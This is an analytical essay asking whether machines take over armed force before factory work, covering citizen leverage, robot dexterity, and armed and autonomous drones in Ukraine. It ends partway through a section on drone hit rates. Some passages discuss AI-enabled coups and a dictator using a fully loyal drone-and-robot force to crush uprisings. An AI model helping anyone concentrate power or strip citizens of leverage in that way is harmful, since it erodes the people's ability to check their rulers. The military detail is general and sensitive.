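# Low-dexterity coercion: drones, loitering munitions, sentry guns and whether force automates before the factory

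## The order of automation and the claim that force could come before the factory

Low-dexterity coercion is the use of machines to make people act, or not act, by hurting or threatening them in ways that require little dexterity. Dexterity is skill in handling objects by touch and force, as in grasping, fitting, turning and joining. A machine needs a lot of it to assemble gearboxes, but an aircraft needs hardly any to bomb a factory. Air forces have flown uncrewed aircraft that can drop bombs since the early 2000s.

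If hurting people takes much less manual dexterity than making things, machines could take over armed force while factories still depend on human labour. This differs from a common expectation that artificial intelligence (AI) will replace clerks first, then factory workers, and finally soldiers and police. The order matters politically because governments have long depended on ordinary people for both kinds of work.

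### Why rulers depend on people

Rulers need people to keep records and assess taxes, to produce the goods that taxes come from, and to carry rifles. These people can refuse, stall or leave, which gives a ruler a reason to treat them tolerably and sometimes to share power with them. This citizen leverage comes from the ruler's need for their work and does not depend on voting, so it exists in dictatorships too.

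In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that this dependence may do more than elections to keep states in line with what their people want. They point out that even tax collection relies on most people complying without constant coercion, and that even the most totalitarian state has to staff its security services with people. Armed service gives citizens collective power over the government, because its own forces may overthrow it, or stand by while someone else does, if it badly harms the population from which it recruits. Individual soldiers and units can also refuse particular orders.

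The historical record lends this some support. In *Tearing at the Seams?*, von Knebel (2026) reviews the literature on how democracies arose and reports that leaders found large armies easier to raise when they extended political rights to the people they called up, and that most European laws on universal suffrage date from around the time of major wars. Industry's growing need for educated workers also encouraged the extension of political rights. The timing alone proves little, since wars also topple governments and discredit elites, and von Knebel concedes that the samples are small and that there are many confounding factors. But there is less support for the rival explanation that elites gave way because they feared an armed populace, so citizens seem to have gained more from serving in the army than from being able to fight it. Across the world, gun ownership hardly correlates with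 democracy, and Libyans, who had about 15.5 guns per 100 people in 2007, still needed NATO's air power to bring down Muammar al-Qaddafi.

Kulveit and colleagues also point to rentier states, whose governments live off oil revenue or similar income and need little from taxpayers. Citizens there have less leverage over the state, and rulers can spend the money on keeping the army and the social elite loyal. Soldiers still have leverage because the ruler has to keep them content. If armed force ran without citizens, the state would be in the opposite position, still needing its workers but not its soldiers.

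Medieval Europe may be the nearest precedent. *War by Other Means*, an essay on robotic warfare (Severini, 2026), notes that small, wealthy military elites held coercive power there. In a 2015 discussion with the psychologist Kahneman about the future of the masses, the historian Harari attributed the failure of medieval peasant uprisings to the peasants' lack of power. Peasants grew the food everyone ate, yet had little say in how their lords ruled them. The analogy is weak because peasants were also scattered and mostly illiterate, but it gives some reason to doubt that people's leverage as workers can make up for the loss of their leverage as fighters.

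### Office, factory, force

The office-factory-force order is the expectation that AI replaces clerical and administrative work first, physical production second, and soldiers and police last. The order puts office work first because a program that can do a clerk's job runs on existing computers, and anyone with enough of them can run a million copies. Manufacturers have to build each robot that does a fitter's job, and designers have to solve problems of touch and grip. People handle these problems without thinking, but machines find them hard, a mismatch that roboticists call Moravec's paradox.

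Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, forecasts three stages of automation in *The Industrial Explosion*. AI will first direct human labourers and make them more productive. Robots will then replace the labourers in fully autonomous factories, and very small machines will eventually build structures at the scale of molecules. During the first stage, factory workers can still withhold labour that their employers need, but clerks may no longer be able to.

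By one measure, language models could speed up far more office work than factory work. Anthropic's report *Labor market impacts* uses a score for each task in an occupation: 1 if a language model alone could at least double the speed of the work, 0.5 if that would take additional software, and 0 otherwise. Yanatma (2026), in *How AI will reshape work*, lists the average scores for 22 groups of occupations. The average is 90% for office and administrative work, 19% for production, 18.4% for installation and repair, and 16.9% for construction. Actual use is much lower, at 34.3% even for office work.

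Protective services, which include police officers and guards, score 31.6%, higher than production. This is not evidence that force automates before the factory, because the score measures what a language model could speed up, which in a police station is presumably reports and records. The 22 groups also exclude the armed forces, and the task scores reflect the language models of early 2023. The scores support the first step of the order but do not show where force belongs in it.

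The last step rests more on assumption than on argument. Soldiers and police search houses, climb stairs, hold streets and handcuff people who resist. A robot that did all this would need hands at least as good as a factory robot's and some judgement in dealing with frightened or hostile strangers. Jim Perkins, a US Army reserve major writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, comes closest to defending the step outright. He argues that autonomous weapons are far harder to create, and far more contentious, than the automation of low-skilled jobs. He expects armies to automate personnel paperwork and manual support work long before they have robot fighters. He adds that an institution that struggles to give its staff a usable system for official travel has much to overcome before it fields a lethal autonomous robot.

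Perkins wrote in about 2019, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Severini reports that both sides in that war have since fielded fully autonomous drones that killed soldiers. Perkins's point about difficulty is now weak for that kind of weapon, but it is still much stronger for a robot that makes arrests.

Other orders are possible. The historian Harold James (2023) starts from the medieval division of society into those who pray and think, those who fight and those who work. He argues that the Industrial Revolution reduced the need for workers, that AI is now making fighters obsolete, and that the thinkers remain. The scores for office work make it doubtful that the thinkers will be spared. Forethought's *Which type of transformative AI will come first?* suggests that people might be able to change the sequence, and lists what could decide it, namely technical requirements, investment,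 the speed of adoption, and deliberate efforts to favour one technology over another. Dexterity affects only the technical requirements. Investment could also change the order, because a government at war may fund weapons that a peacetime government would not develop.

### The inversion claim

The inversion claim is that machines could take over force before the factory because force needs less dexterity. It breaks down into five premises:

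1. Destroying things and threatening people take less dexterity than making things.
2. Weapons that exploit this difference already work.
3. The people whom these weapons still need can become few without dexterous robots.
4. Destruction and threat are enough for what a ruler wants from force.
5. Factories must wait for dexterous machines, and states can obtain the weapons meanwhile.

Premise 1 is only about the physical task, so it could be true even if no army had ever bought a drone. Hitting a target with a bullet takes less dexterity than fastening a bolt, because the bullet only has to reach the target, while the bolt has to enter its hole at the right angle and turn until it is tight.

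Premise 2 covers several kinds of weapon. An armed drone is an uncrewed aircraft that carries a weapon or is itself one. A loitering munition waits in the air until a target appears, then destroys itself in hitting it. A remote weapon station is a gun on a powered mount, which a person aims and fires using a screen. A sentry gun is a fixed gun whose sensors find and track intruders, and it fires on a person's order or on its own. Ground robots are uncrewed land vehicles, armed or unarmed, that people usually drive remotely. With a remote-controlled weapon, a person elsewhere chooses the target and gives the order to fire. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks a target without a further human decision.

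The inversion claim could be false even if both of these premises are true. Somebody has to charge the batteries, load the ammunition, repair what breaks and interpret the camera footage. Much of that is handwork, so automated force may still depend on human dexterity. Premise 3 has to rule this out, and it also has to address the need for human thinking. Gartzke, in *Democracy and Robots*, a set of lecture slides on automation and popular rule, accepts that armies cannot take every human off the battlefield because war requires cognition, and the political scientist Jon Lindsay objects that AI makes people more important in war.

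Premise 4 is about politics. A ruler may be able to clear a crowd from a square with a credible threat to shoot, but the same ruler also wants taxes, harvests and the arrest of a particular man, preferably alive. A drone can kill someone who will not pay taxes, but killing him does not collect the money. Gartzke expects automated repression to make it easier for governments to take what they want, but he makes an exception for knowledge work, which he thinks rulers cannot coerce and have to reward.

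The timing depends on premise 5, which people who are optimistic about robots dispute. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* argues that AI that can do cognitive work could also do physical work, because the machinery it would need is relatively straightforward to build. If so, factory automation may not lag for long, and force might be automated only a few years earlier or no earlier at all. A further difficulty is that weapons are made in factories, and until those factories are automated, their workers can stop work.

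### Three measures of automation

Whether force comes first also depends on which of three measures of automation is used. Machine share is how much of the result, whether damage done or goods made, machines deliver. Crew need is how many people each unit of the result still requires. Independence is whether the activity would continue if the people in it refused to take part. In a launderette with twenty washing machines and one attendant, machines do nearly all the washing, and crew need is low because the same work by hand would take a roomful of people. But the launderette has no independence, because the washing stops when the attendant locks the door and goes home.

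Whether force automates before the factory may depend on the measure. A remotely flown drone already has a machine share near the maximum, because the aircraft and its missile do all the damage. But it may still need a large crew, and it stays on the ground if the pilots walk out. Citizen leverage depends most on independence, and a high machine share alone changes it little. Crew need also matters, because a ruler can select, pay and watch fifty operators far more easily than fifty thousand conscripts.

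The writers who have argued towards the inversion claim do not all use the same measure. Harari is unusual in saying which comes first. In his conversation with Kahneman, he said of the military value of the masses that "it's done, it's over", and thought the economy might follow. His claim is about crew need, because he also said that armies still require experts, in much smaller numbers. Von Knebel takes a similar position, and expects drones to reduce governments' reliance on citizens without replacing the whole defence workforce in the near term.

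Other writers focus on a ruler's independence from human soldiers. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse describe a dictator who builds a totally loyal military and police force of drones and robots and uses it to put down uprisings. Severini argues that desertion and mutiny stop being problems once robots predominate, though he grants that humans still predominate on the battlefield, and he expects the leverage soldiers lose to pass to the firms that make the machines. Hannah Arendt had considered robot soldiers by 1970. Smith (2014), in *The Robot Lords and the end of People Power*, feared that cheap robot armies would make popular uprisings obsolete, and a 2025 Forethought report on AI-enabled coups takes up the same worry. Gartzke thinks the threat to democracy comes from industrial and military automation combined, so the order matters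 less to him.

Perkins's objection in the Modern War Institute article, however, is to autonomous weapons, and so mainly to independence. It is much weaker against a ruler who is content with remote-controlled weapons and a small, well-paid crew.

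## How much dexterity destroying takes, and how much making takes

Fighting machines and factory machines draw on four abilities: moving, aiming, recognising things and handling objects. Only handling counts as dexterity. Premise 1 of the inversion claim holds if destroying and threatening rely mainly on the other three, while making relies heavily on handling.

Engineers have made great progress in getting robots to move. In *Ken Goldberg on why your robot butler isn’t here yet*, an interview from about 2024, the Berkeley roboticist named two big successes of the previous decade: four-propeller drones and four-legged robots. Once engineers could make a drone hover stably, they could control its flight very precisely. The four-legged robots can cross rubble, and can fall down some stairs, get up and carry on. Walking requires contact with the ground, but it doesn't require the robot to move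 an object to a chosen place.

Aiming means lining something up with a target and correcting as either moves. Machines have long done some of this unaided. In *Killing Made Easy* (2012), the roboticist Noel Sharkey pointed out that a cruise missile can change course by satellite navigation after launch.

Recognition is more uneven. Computers became much better at naming the objects in a picture around 2012, when researchers began running neural networks on graphics chips. Telling a fighter from a civilian is much harder. Sharkey argued that a robot could use its sensors to detect that something was human but not much else, and that the laws of war define a civilian only as someone who is not a combatant, which gives a programmer no definition to write down. His account of sensors is dated, but his examples of children forced to carry empty rifles and insurgents burying their dead still apply.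 A machine that fails in such cases lacks judgement, which more dexterity would not provide.

### Why contact is hard

An object has three coordinates for its position and three for its orientation, so a robot arm needs at least six joints to place it anywhere at any angle. A hand with fingers has perhaps 20 degrees of freedom, or independent ways of moving. Goldberg points out that the number of possible postures grows exponentially with the degrees of freedom. If every joint had only ten settings, six joints would allow a million postures, and twenty would allow a hundred million trillion.

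The robot also has to cope with errors in its vision and movement. If it slightly misjudges the position of a wine glass, it knocks the glass over instead of gripping it. Friction also makes an object's movement hard to predict. If you push a pencil across a table with one finger, it soon swings to one side, in a direction that depends on tiny points of contact nobody can see. Goldberg thinks no sensor or physical model will ever predict the pencil's path exactly. People can't predict it either, so they surround the pencil with their fingers before closing them.

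Robot designers can copy this trick. At Delft University of Technology, Mariano Ramírez Montero and colleagues fitted a rigid robot arm with 38 centimetres of tapered silicone that curls around things like an octopus's arm. According to In Touch with Science's *An octopus-like robot arm can miss its mark* (2026), the robot can reach to one side of a toy and still pick it up. A shape that tolerates poor aim can therefore make up for some lack of dexterity. It helps less with pushing a plug into a socket, because the plug has to go in straight.

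Parts that bend or vary are even harder for robots to handle. Goldberg singles out cables, fabrics and bags, which change shape in ways that are hard to model or even to see, and notes that every chicken breast a kitchen robot handled would be slightly different. Cables matter most for manufacturing because almost every electrical product contains some.

A weapon avoids nearly all of this. It touches its target once, and the attacker rarely cares how the target moves afterwards. Some inaccuracy is often acceptable too, since an explosion a metre away may still wreck a lorry, whereas a plug a few millimetres out of line does not go in. If one cheap drone misses, the attacker can send another. Goldberg similarly notes that a warehouse can tolerate dropping about 1% of its parcels, but a surgeon cannot be so careless. How much error is acceptable in armed force depends on how much the people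 in command mind hitting the wrong person.

### Brooks on touch

Rodney Brooks, whose companies have built vacuum cleaners, military robots and factory robots, thinks most developers of humanoid robots underestimate the importance of touch. His autumn 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, describes two films from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University, Sweden. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, her fingertips are anaesthetised. She can still feel the rest of her hand and the forces in her muscles, but she fumbles in the box, fails to pick up a match that has dropped on the table, and takes four times as long. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, roughly 1,000 at the tip of each finger.

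Brooks then asks why machine learning has worked so well for speech, pictures and text, and whether it will work for hands. He argues that in all three areas, engineers already knew how to capture the signal in a form that kept what mattered. Telephone engineers, for instance, had spent decades learning which parts of a voice a listener needs. There is no equivalent for touch, which nobody can yet record, store, send or replay. In 2025, Figure and Tesla, two companies that build humanoid robots, were training them on videos of people's hands, which show where the fingers go but not how hard they press. Brooks concluded that the first profitable humanoid robot with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away.

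One reader objected that a woman born without a sense of touch lives independently and has a job. Brooks replied that she works as a law clerk, and that her dexterity is nowhere near what manual factory jobs require. Another reader suggested that robots could use other sensors, such as infrared or ultrasound. Brooks said he didn't object to that, only to learning from ordinary cameras alone. His argument is therefore narrower than his title, giving good reason to think that handling takes more than vision, but weaker reason to think that engineers will need ten years to supply the rest.

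### What robot hands can do in 2026

Dexterity has no standard unit, so researchers measure how often a machine finishes a task. Generalist AI, a robotics company, defines mastery more broadly, as a combination of reliability, speed and improvisation. Its GEN-1 model succeeds 99% of the time on certain tasks, compared with about 64% for the previous model, according to Robotics and Automation News (2026). It also works up to three times faster and needs only about an hour of data from a particular robot to learn a new task.

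The company told The Robot Report that even 99% can be too low. Suppose a product takes 50 handling operations, each succeeds 99% of the time, and nobody corrects the failures. The chance that all 50 succeed is 0.99 to the power of 50, about 61%, so roughly two in five products would be faulty. For 99% of products to come out right, each operation would have to succeed about 99.98% of the time.

Improvisation is harder to achieve than reliability. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that Figure's robots finished 56% of their trials of tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 homes they had never seen before. Without the company's data on human behaviour, they finished 9%. Brooks had doubted that such data could produce dexterity, so the result counts somewhat against him. But he also quotes his colleague Benjie Holson,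 who observes that a robot can fold towels with an accuracy of one to three centimetres and hands that only open and close. Success with towels is therefore weak evidence that robots can handle screws.

Robots have done finer work in demonstrations. Kardoudi (2026), in *Dexterous robot hand learns the delicate art of silk embroidery*, reports that a hand from the Chinese company Agilink has learned to split silk strands, thread a needle and stitch, with a master embroiderer guiding its training. The hand Boston Dynamics has built for its Atlas robot is about the size of a person's and has 13 degrees of freedom. It drills holes in wood and tightens a nut with its fingertips, according to Kim (2026) in South Korea's *Financial News*.

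A hand that does one task well in such a filmed demonstration may do badly at the next. Hardware is a problem too. Boston Dynamics wants a hand that is strong enough for heavy objects and won't break if it hits a table or the robot falls over. *How Atlas’ Four Finger Robot Hand Gets Superhuman Grip and Control* (Lee, 2026) quotes *IEEE Spectrum*'s judgment that hands which pack everything into a human shape end up fragile or expensive, and for now are good only for research and demonstrations.

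The weakness shows most clearly in assembly. *Evo-DexBench* (Cheng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tested six robot-control programs on 30 simulated tasks in six families, using hands with 123 touch sensors each. In each family, the programs learned four tasks from 50 human demonstrations apiece and a fifth from only eight, so the researchers could see whether skill carried over between tasks. The best program succeeded in 24.4% of trials overall, and in about 60% on the well-practised tasks that involved turning things, such as taps. On assembly, which meant lining up two parts with two hands and fitting them together, no program got much above 5%.

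But the test did not include the newest general models, which have become much better at controlling robots within months. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks robot-control systems across many benchmarks and puts two large language models at the top, ahead of every program designed for robots. By its index, relative capability rose more than ninefold in the three months to late November 2026, after rising 2.4-fold in the previous year. Precision tasks showed no measurable progress during that year, but the leading system's odds of success on them then rose 21-fold. On five older benchmarks, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 25% to 43%.

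Playground also finds that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved. Getting a general model to work in a particular plant also takes effort. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) lists the computing, software and data pipelines that developers need, though the company sells these as a service and so has a reason to stress the difficulty. Three months is also a short period from which to project a trend. Even so, Brooks's ten years now look too long. Handling is still the weakest of the four abilities, but it may not be for much longer.

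### One drone, attacking and under assembly

The table lists, in general terms, what a small drone does when it strikes a vehicle and what a worker does to assemble the same drone.

| Strike | Ability | Assembly | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take off and climb | Movement | Pick parts out of trays | Contact |
| Fly to the area | Movement | Fasten the motors to the frame | Contact |
| Find the vehicle | Recognition | Join wires and push in plugs | Contact |
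| Follow it as it moves | Aim | Tuck cables away from the propellers | Contact |
| Hit it | Aim, then one collision | Inspect the finished drone | Recognition, some contact |

The strike's only contact is the collision, which requires no grip or fine adjustment of force, whereas almost every step of the assembly requires both. Bending a cable into place is especially awkward for a robot because the cable springs back.

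The strike column starts at take-off, so it leaves out the handling beforehand, when somebody carries the drone outside and fits a battery. If these jobs count as part of the strike, destroying takes some dexterity, though still much less than assembly. Threatening may take less than either, since a drone hovering over a square can frighten people without touching anything.

Other kinds of force take much more dexterity. To handcuff a struggling man, a robot would have to hold a soft, heavy body that moves unpredictably, firmly enough to stop him but not so firmly that it breaks his wrist. That is at least as difficult as wiring a drone. Premise 1 is true of destruction and of threats from a distance, but probably false of arrests, searches and other police work done within arm's reach of people.

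### More ways to break than to make

Destruction should also generally take less skill because a machine's parts can be arranged in an enormous number of ways, and only a few of them work. The maker has to produce one of those few, while almost any other arrangement will do for an attacker. Suppose a machine needs all 50 of its parts, and a clumsy blow has a one-in-ten chance of breaking each part, independently of the rest. The machine's chance of surviving is then 0.9 to the power of 50, or about half of one percent, and the attacker doesn't need to know which part broke.

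The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu make a similar moral argument in *Unfit for the Future* (2012), that people can harm each other more easily than they can benefit each other. Most drivers could kill several people on any day by steering into a crowd, but very few ever get the chance to save that many lives. Vaccines and clean water have saved more people than any driver could kill, but they took many skilled people years of coordinated work, so they tend to support the claim that benefiting people is harder. The argument supports premise 1 only indirectly, because it is about how much harm one person can do, not about manual dexterity.

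The asymmetry between destroying and making is also weaker than the arithmetic implies, because armies keep spares, power grids have alternative routes, and wounded people recover. It weakens further when the attacker is selective. A ruler who wants to kill one man in a crowd, or stop a factory without wrecking its machines, can accept only a few of the possible outcomes, much like someone making something. Most of the extra difficulty is in recognition and aim, though, and dexterity is needed mainly when the ruler wants the man alive or the machines intact.

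Sharkey describes how weapons have let people kill from further and further away, from stones and spears through bows and cannon to bombers and missiles. Over that history, much of the dexterity needed in war moved to the people who prepare and supply the weapons. A swordsman needed skilled hands at the moment of killing, whereas a gun crew needed them to load and maintain the gun, and gunsmiths needed them to make it.

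### Is Moravec's paradox a good guide?

The claim that handwork is hard for robots often rests on Moravec's paradox, which critics have disputed. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily reach adult level in intelligence tests or at draughts, but could hardly acquire a one-year-old's skill in perception and movement. He attributed this to evolution, since perception and movement had been evolving for a billion years and abstract thought for perhaps 100,000.

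The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), objects that nobody has ever tested the paradox. A fair test would take a sample of all tasks and compare how hard each is for people and for machines. Many tasks are easy for both, such as noughts and crosses, and many are hard for both, such as predicting share prices. Researchers ignore these as uninteresting. They are left with tasks that are easy only for people or only for machines, so their choice of tasks creates the pattern.

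Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, defends a more modest version. He agrees that Moravec's explanation is inadequate, since communication is an old skill and computers still do it far faster than people. He calculates that the human genome holds about 400 megabytes, while the brain's connections would fill about 100 terabytes, so evolution can have designed only how the brain learns. On his account, machines should lag in skills that are both old and valuable for survival, because evolution has had the time and the pressure to perfect how people learn them. He expects the jobs of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to be hard to automate.

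Neither version of the paradox explains why drones fly so well. Flying, chasing and striking are evolutionarily old skills, as falcons show, yet machines could do all three before they could reliably push in a plug. Physical contact explains the difference better than evolutionary age does. Premise 1 therefore doesn't need the paradox, since it only compares how much handling two physical jobs involve.

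Narayanan's criticism weakens premise 5 but not premise 1. He warns that the paradox gives false comfort about robots, and recalls that computer vision was a standard example of a hard problem until it suddenly improved. The precision results in Playground's index look like the start of a similar improvement. If handling improves as fast as vision did, making will still take more dexterity than destroying, but factories will soon have that dexterity.

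### A factory helps the machine and an enemy hinders it

The dexterity a machine needs also depends on its setting. A factory is a cooperative setting because its owners can arrange it to suit the machine. They can deliver each part to the same spot at the same angle, keep the light constant and fence people out. Suppliers may also redesign the product. Brooks describes how soft postal packaging and robots' suction cups developed together, so that suction cups now grab soft packages faster and more easily than any other method.

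On a battlefield, the enemy tries to make the machine fail by hiding, building shelters, spreading decoys and jamming radio links. Sharkey describes an armed ground robot called SWORDS, three of which the United States sent to Iraq in 2007. American special forces nicknamed it the Taliban Re-supply Vehicle, because fighters could wait for it to roll past, tip it over and take its gun. The nickname was probably more a joke than a record of events, since Sharkey found no sign that the robots ever saw action. The worry is still reasonable, whereas a robot that assembles gearboxes doesn't have to be designed to withstand an opponent.

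Force requires little dexterity, but it depends heavily on recognition, protection and the ability to adapt when an opponent changes tactics. These demands can make it hard to automate, so we can't infer from premise 1 alone that force is easier to automate than making things.

However, how hostile the setting is depends on the target. An army has engineers who study a new weapon and look for ways around it. A bridge can't move out of the way. An unarmed crowd in its own city has some defences, such as the hooded jackets British teenagers used to foil surveillance cameras, but far fewer than an army. The objection is therefore strongest for war between states and weakest for a government that turns its weapons on its own citizens, the case that matters most for citizen leverage.

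### Factories that never needed hands

Much of manufacturing already does without dexterity. Factories have used robot arms for about sixty years, and Brooks reports that the most common robot hand is still a mid-1960s design with two parallel fingers that open and close. One German firm, Schunk, sells more than 1,000 varieties. Suction cups are the other common type. According to Brooks, nobody has yet made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial work. Engineers instead chose tasks that a two-fingered gripper could do and redesigned others to suit it.

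This is a serious qualification. Making things takes a lot of dexterity only where nobody has yet found a way to avoid it, and some factories were highly automated, measured by the share of work done by machines, long before anyone armed a drone. The reply is that the remaining handwork still gives workers power over production, even if it is only 5% of the work in a plant. Brooks has visited well over 100 factories in six countries and says he has seen people doing complex handwork in all of them. On this view, factories can be highly automated without dexterous robots, but they can't run without workers until they have them.

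Studies of automation by occupation do not settle whether the use of force or factory work will be automated first, because they tend to leave out soldiers. The best known, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013), estimated how likely computers were to take over 702 American occupations, none of them military. It treated finger and manual dexterity as obstacles to automation, but still gave team assemblers a 97% probability, compared with 84% for security guards and about 10% for police patrol officers. These estimates suggest that factory work will be automated before policing, but they barely separate assemblers from guards. They also predate recent work on robot hands and the mass use of small armed drones, so they are better evidence of what people expected in 2013 than of which job machines will take over first.

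## Armed drones and loitering munitions

Ukrainian drone units hit Russian targets more than a million times between January and mid-July 2026, according to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Defence Forces of Ukraine have struck more than 1 million enemy targets* (2026). Monthly hits rose from about 105,800 in January to 200,218 in June. Even if the ministry exaggerates, premise 2 of the inversion claim, that weapons needing little dexterity already work, is easy to accept for aircraft. How much of this is automated is less clear, because "drone" covers both aircraft that a person steers all the way and aircraft that pick their own targets.

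### Kinds of armed drone

Large remotely piloted aircraft, such as the American MQ-9 Reaper and Turkey's smaller Bayraktar TB2, take off from a runway, circle for many hours, release guided missiles or bombs and return. Crews on the ground, sometimes on another continent, control them by radio or satellite. The aircraft are slow and easy to detect on radar, so they have done best against enemies with weak air defences.

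First-person-view (FPV) drones are far smaller and cheaper. The pilot watches the drone's camera feed, usually through goggles, and flies the drone into the target, where it explodes. CNAS, a think tank in Washington, credits Ukraine with first using racing drones this way and says Russian forces quickly copied Ukraine's successes. Heavier drones drop bombs or lay mines, then return to reload.

FPV drones overlap with loitering munitions such as Russia's Lancet, since an FPV pilot can also wait and look around before attacking. The long-range Geran drones that Russia developed from Iran's Shahed are harder to classify. Early ones flew to coordinates entered before launch, which made them slow, cheap cruise missiles rather than loitering munitions. Some now carry cameras and, as Moroziuk (2026) describes in *'Very difficult to defeat'*, radios that form a mesh network, in which each drone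 relays signals to the next.

Armed drones and loitering munitions resemble two much older weapons, the guided missile and the mine. A guided missile flies to a target that somebody has already chosen. A mine waits for its target, but it can't move, and its trigger barely distinguishes one target from another. A loitering munition can wait like a mine and then fly to its target like a missile. *Automating the Kill Chain*, an essay on military robotics, describes the semi-autonomous drones in Ukraine as not much smarter than a guided missile, and the mine as a crude autonomous weapon. So machines could fly to a target, or kill without a further human decision, long before anyone built an FPV drone. The newer weapons are cheaper and carry a camera, so an attacker can pick out a particular soldier or lorry and try again after a miss.

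### Harpy and Kargu-2

Israel developed the Harpy loitering munition in the 1980s to destroy air-defence radars. Its crew launches it towards an area where they expect to find radars, and it circles there until it detects the right type of signal, then dives on the source. Nobody approves the specific target, which makes Harpy an autonomous weapon, and it entered service decades before neural networks could reliably recognise a lorry. Radars were easy to recognise because a working radar, unlike a soldier lying in a ditch, broadcasts a distinctive signal that reveals its position. Harpy can't tell whether a radar is in a field or on a hospital roof, so the crew has to rule out the hospital before launch.

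In March 2021 the United Nations Panel of Experts on Libya described fighting of the previous year, in which government forces attacked retreating convoys loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel listed the Kargu-2, a small loitering munition from the Turkish company STM, among the weapons used to hunt down the convoys. It added that such weapons could attack without a data link to an operator, an ability it called "fire, forget and find". The Kargu-2 became famous when many newspapers then announced the first killing by an autonomous weapon, though it may not have carried out such a killing.

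The panel, however, did not establish that anyone had used the Kargu-2's autonomous mode or that the weapon had killed anybody, and STM's chief executive said it attacks only when an operator gives the order. The evidence is too weak to date the first autonomous killing to this case. The case also matters less now because Severini reports autonomous killings in Ukraine.

### Who does what in a strike

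Soldiers call the sequence from finding a target to destroying it the kill chain. The table divides it into six steps and shows who usually does each one for three kinds of drone in late 2026.

| Step | Ordinary FPV drone | FPV drone with automatic final guidance | Drone that selects its own target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Person, watching video from scout drones | Person, watching video from scout drones | Machine, within an area a person sets |
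| Identify | Person | Person, with help from software | Machine |
| Decide | Person | Person | Person orders the launch, machine picks the target |
| Approach | Person steers | Person steers | Machine |
| Hit | Person steers | Machine | Machine |
| Assess | Person, from video | Person, from video | Person, if there is any footage |

The middle column matches a test flight near Kyiv described in NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026). The drone was a TFL-1, made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, with software trained on hours of combat footage to recognise vehicles, tanks and flying objects. A pilot flew it with a control stick and selected an old car that an employee was driving along a dirt road. When a red flash showed that the drone had locked on, he let go of the stick, and the drone followed the car by itself. Its computer takes over for roughly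 the last 500 metres.

Dozens of Ukrainian units use this drone. A person still picks the target, so it is a remote-controlled weapon that finishes the flight alone, although its makers call it autonomous. Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn also write in *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum* that a human chooses the target and the drone can carry on if the link fails.

Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs The Fourth Law, has described a more autonomous system. In an interview that Noah Smith quoted in May 2026, in an essay reposted by DeLong as *All Non-Drone Militaries Are Obsolete*, he said that a soldier can now mark an area on a smartphone and the drone will fly there, find the enemy, bomb them, check the damage and return. A person would decide only whether and where to send it. However, Azhnyuk sells such systems, and a pilot still chose the car as the target for the drone that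 his staff showed NPR five months later.

Drones already carry the cameras used to find targets, but people still do most of the watching. According to the Australian Army Research Centre, drones supply 86% of the targeting data available to Ukrainian commanders.

Russia has gone furthest towards the last column. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December with drones that use autonomous guidance, and that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. She cites the Ukrainian analyst Ivan Luzghin, who believes Russia is using the city to test and calibrate this guidance, and judging the results from footage civilians publish. He counted about 60 to 65 jet-powered drones sent against Kyiv in daylight within 48 hours. Luzghin is inferring Russia's motives, but daylight raids are otherwise hard to explain, since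 these drones are more effective at night.

### How jamming changed the final approach

An FPV pilot relies on radio to receive video from the drone and to send it commands, and a jammer disrupts both signals with noise. The link is most vulnerable in the last stretch of the flight, because the drone drops low, where hills and trees weaken the signal, and because defenders put jammers close to what they want to protect. In 2023 the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London, estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month. According to Forces News, RUSI named Russian electronic warfare as a leading cause, with roughly one major jamming system for every 10 kilometres of front.

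Designers found two ways round this. One is to unwind a thin optical fibre behind the drone to carry the picture and the commands, so there is no radio signal to jam. The fibre can snag and the drone has to carry the reel, but the pilot keeps control until impact. In mid-2025 Russian forces used such drones to keep the roads into three Ukrainian-held towns under fire, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian drone innovations are likely achieving effects*.

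The other way is on-board guidance. Once the drone has an image of the target to follow, it no longer needs the pilot, so jamming the link doesn't stop it. Designers adopted this mainly to get past jammers, and reducing the need for pilots was at most a secondary benefit. That reason would be weaker for a government attacking its own unarmed citizens. It would meet few jammers and could use ordinary remote-controlled drones, although it would then still need willing pilots.

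Over Kyiv, the same contest has spread to long-range drones, which rely on satellite signals to navigate. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, says in UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine's Electronic Warfare Defenses Can't Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones* that Ukraine's two electronic-warfare "domes" over the city block drones using satellite navigation or radio, but autonomous ones still get through. He says in NV's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026) that the jamming leaves the drones to select targets with their on-board systems.

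Beskrestnov told the Financial Times that a jammed drone's standard program keeps it searching for a target until it runs out of fuel, while a different program has it strike anywhere. *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv now strike wherever they happen* (Stanovych, 2026) quotes the same adviser as saying that defenders can spoil the drones' aim by jamming but can't redirect them or bring them down. Recognizing some building in a large city is far easier than recognizing the right one, so these drones show that a machine can complete every step up to the hit when its commanders don't much care what it destroys, but they are poor evidence that it can be selective.

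### How often drones hit

Between 60% and 80% of Ukraine's FPV drones failed to reach their targets in 2024, depending on the part of the front and the skill of the pilots, according to the RUSI study *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War* (Watling and Reynolds, 2025). Most of those that did reach an armoured vehicle failed to destroy it.

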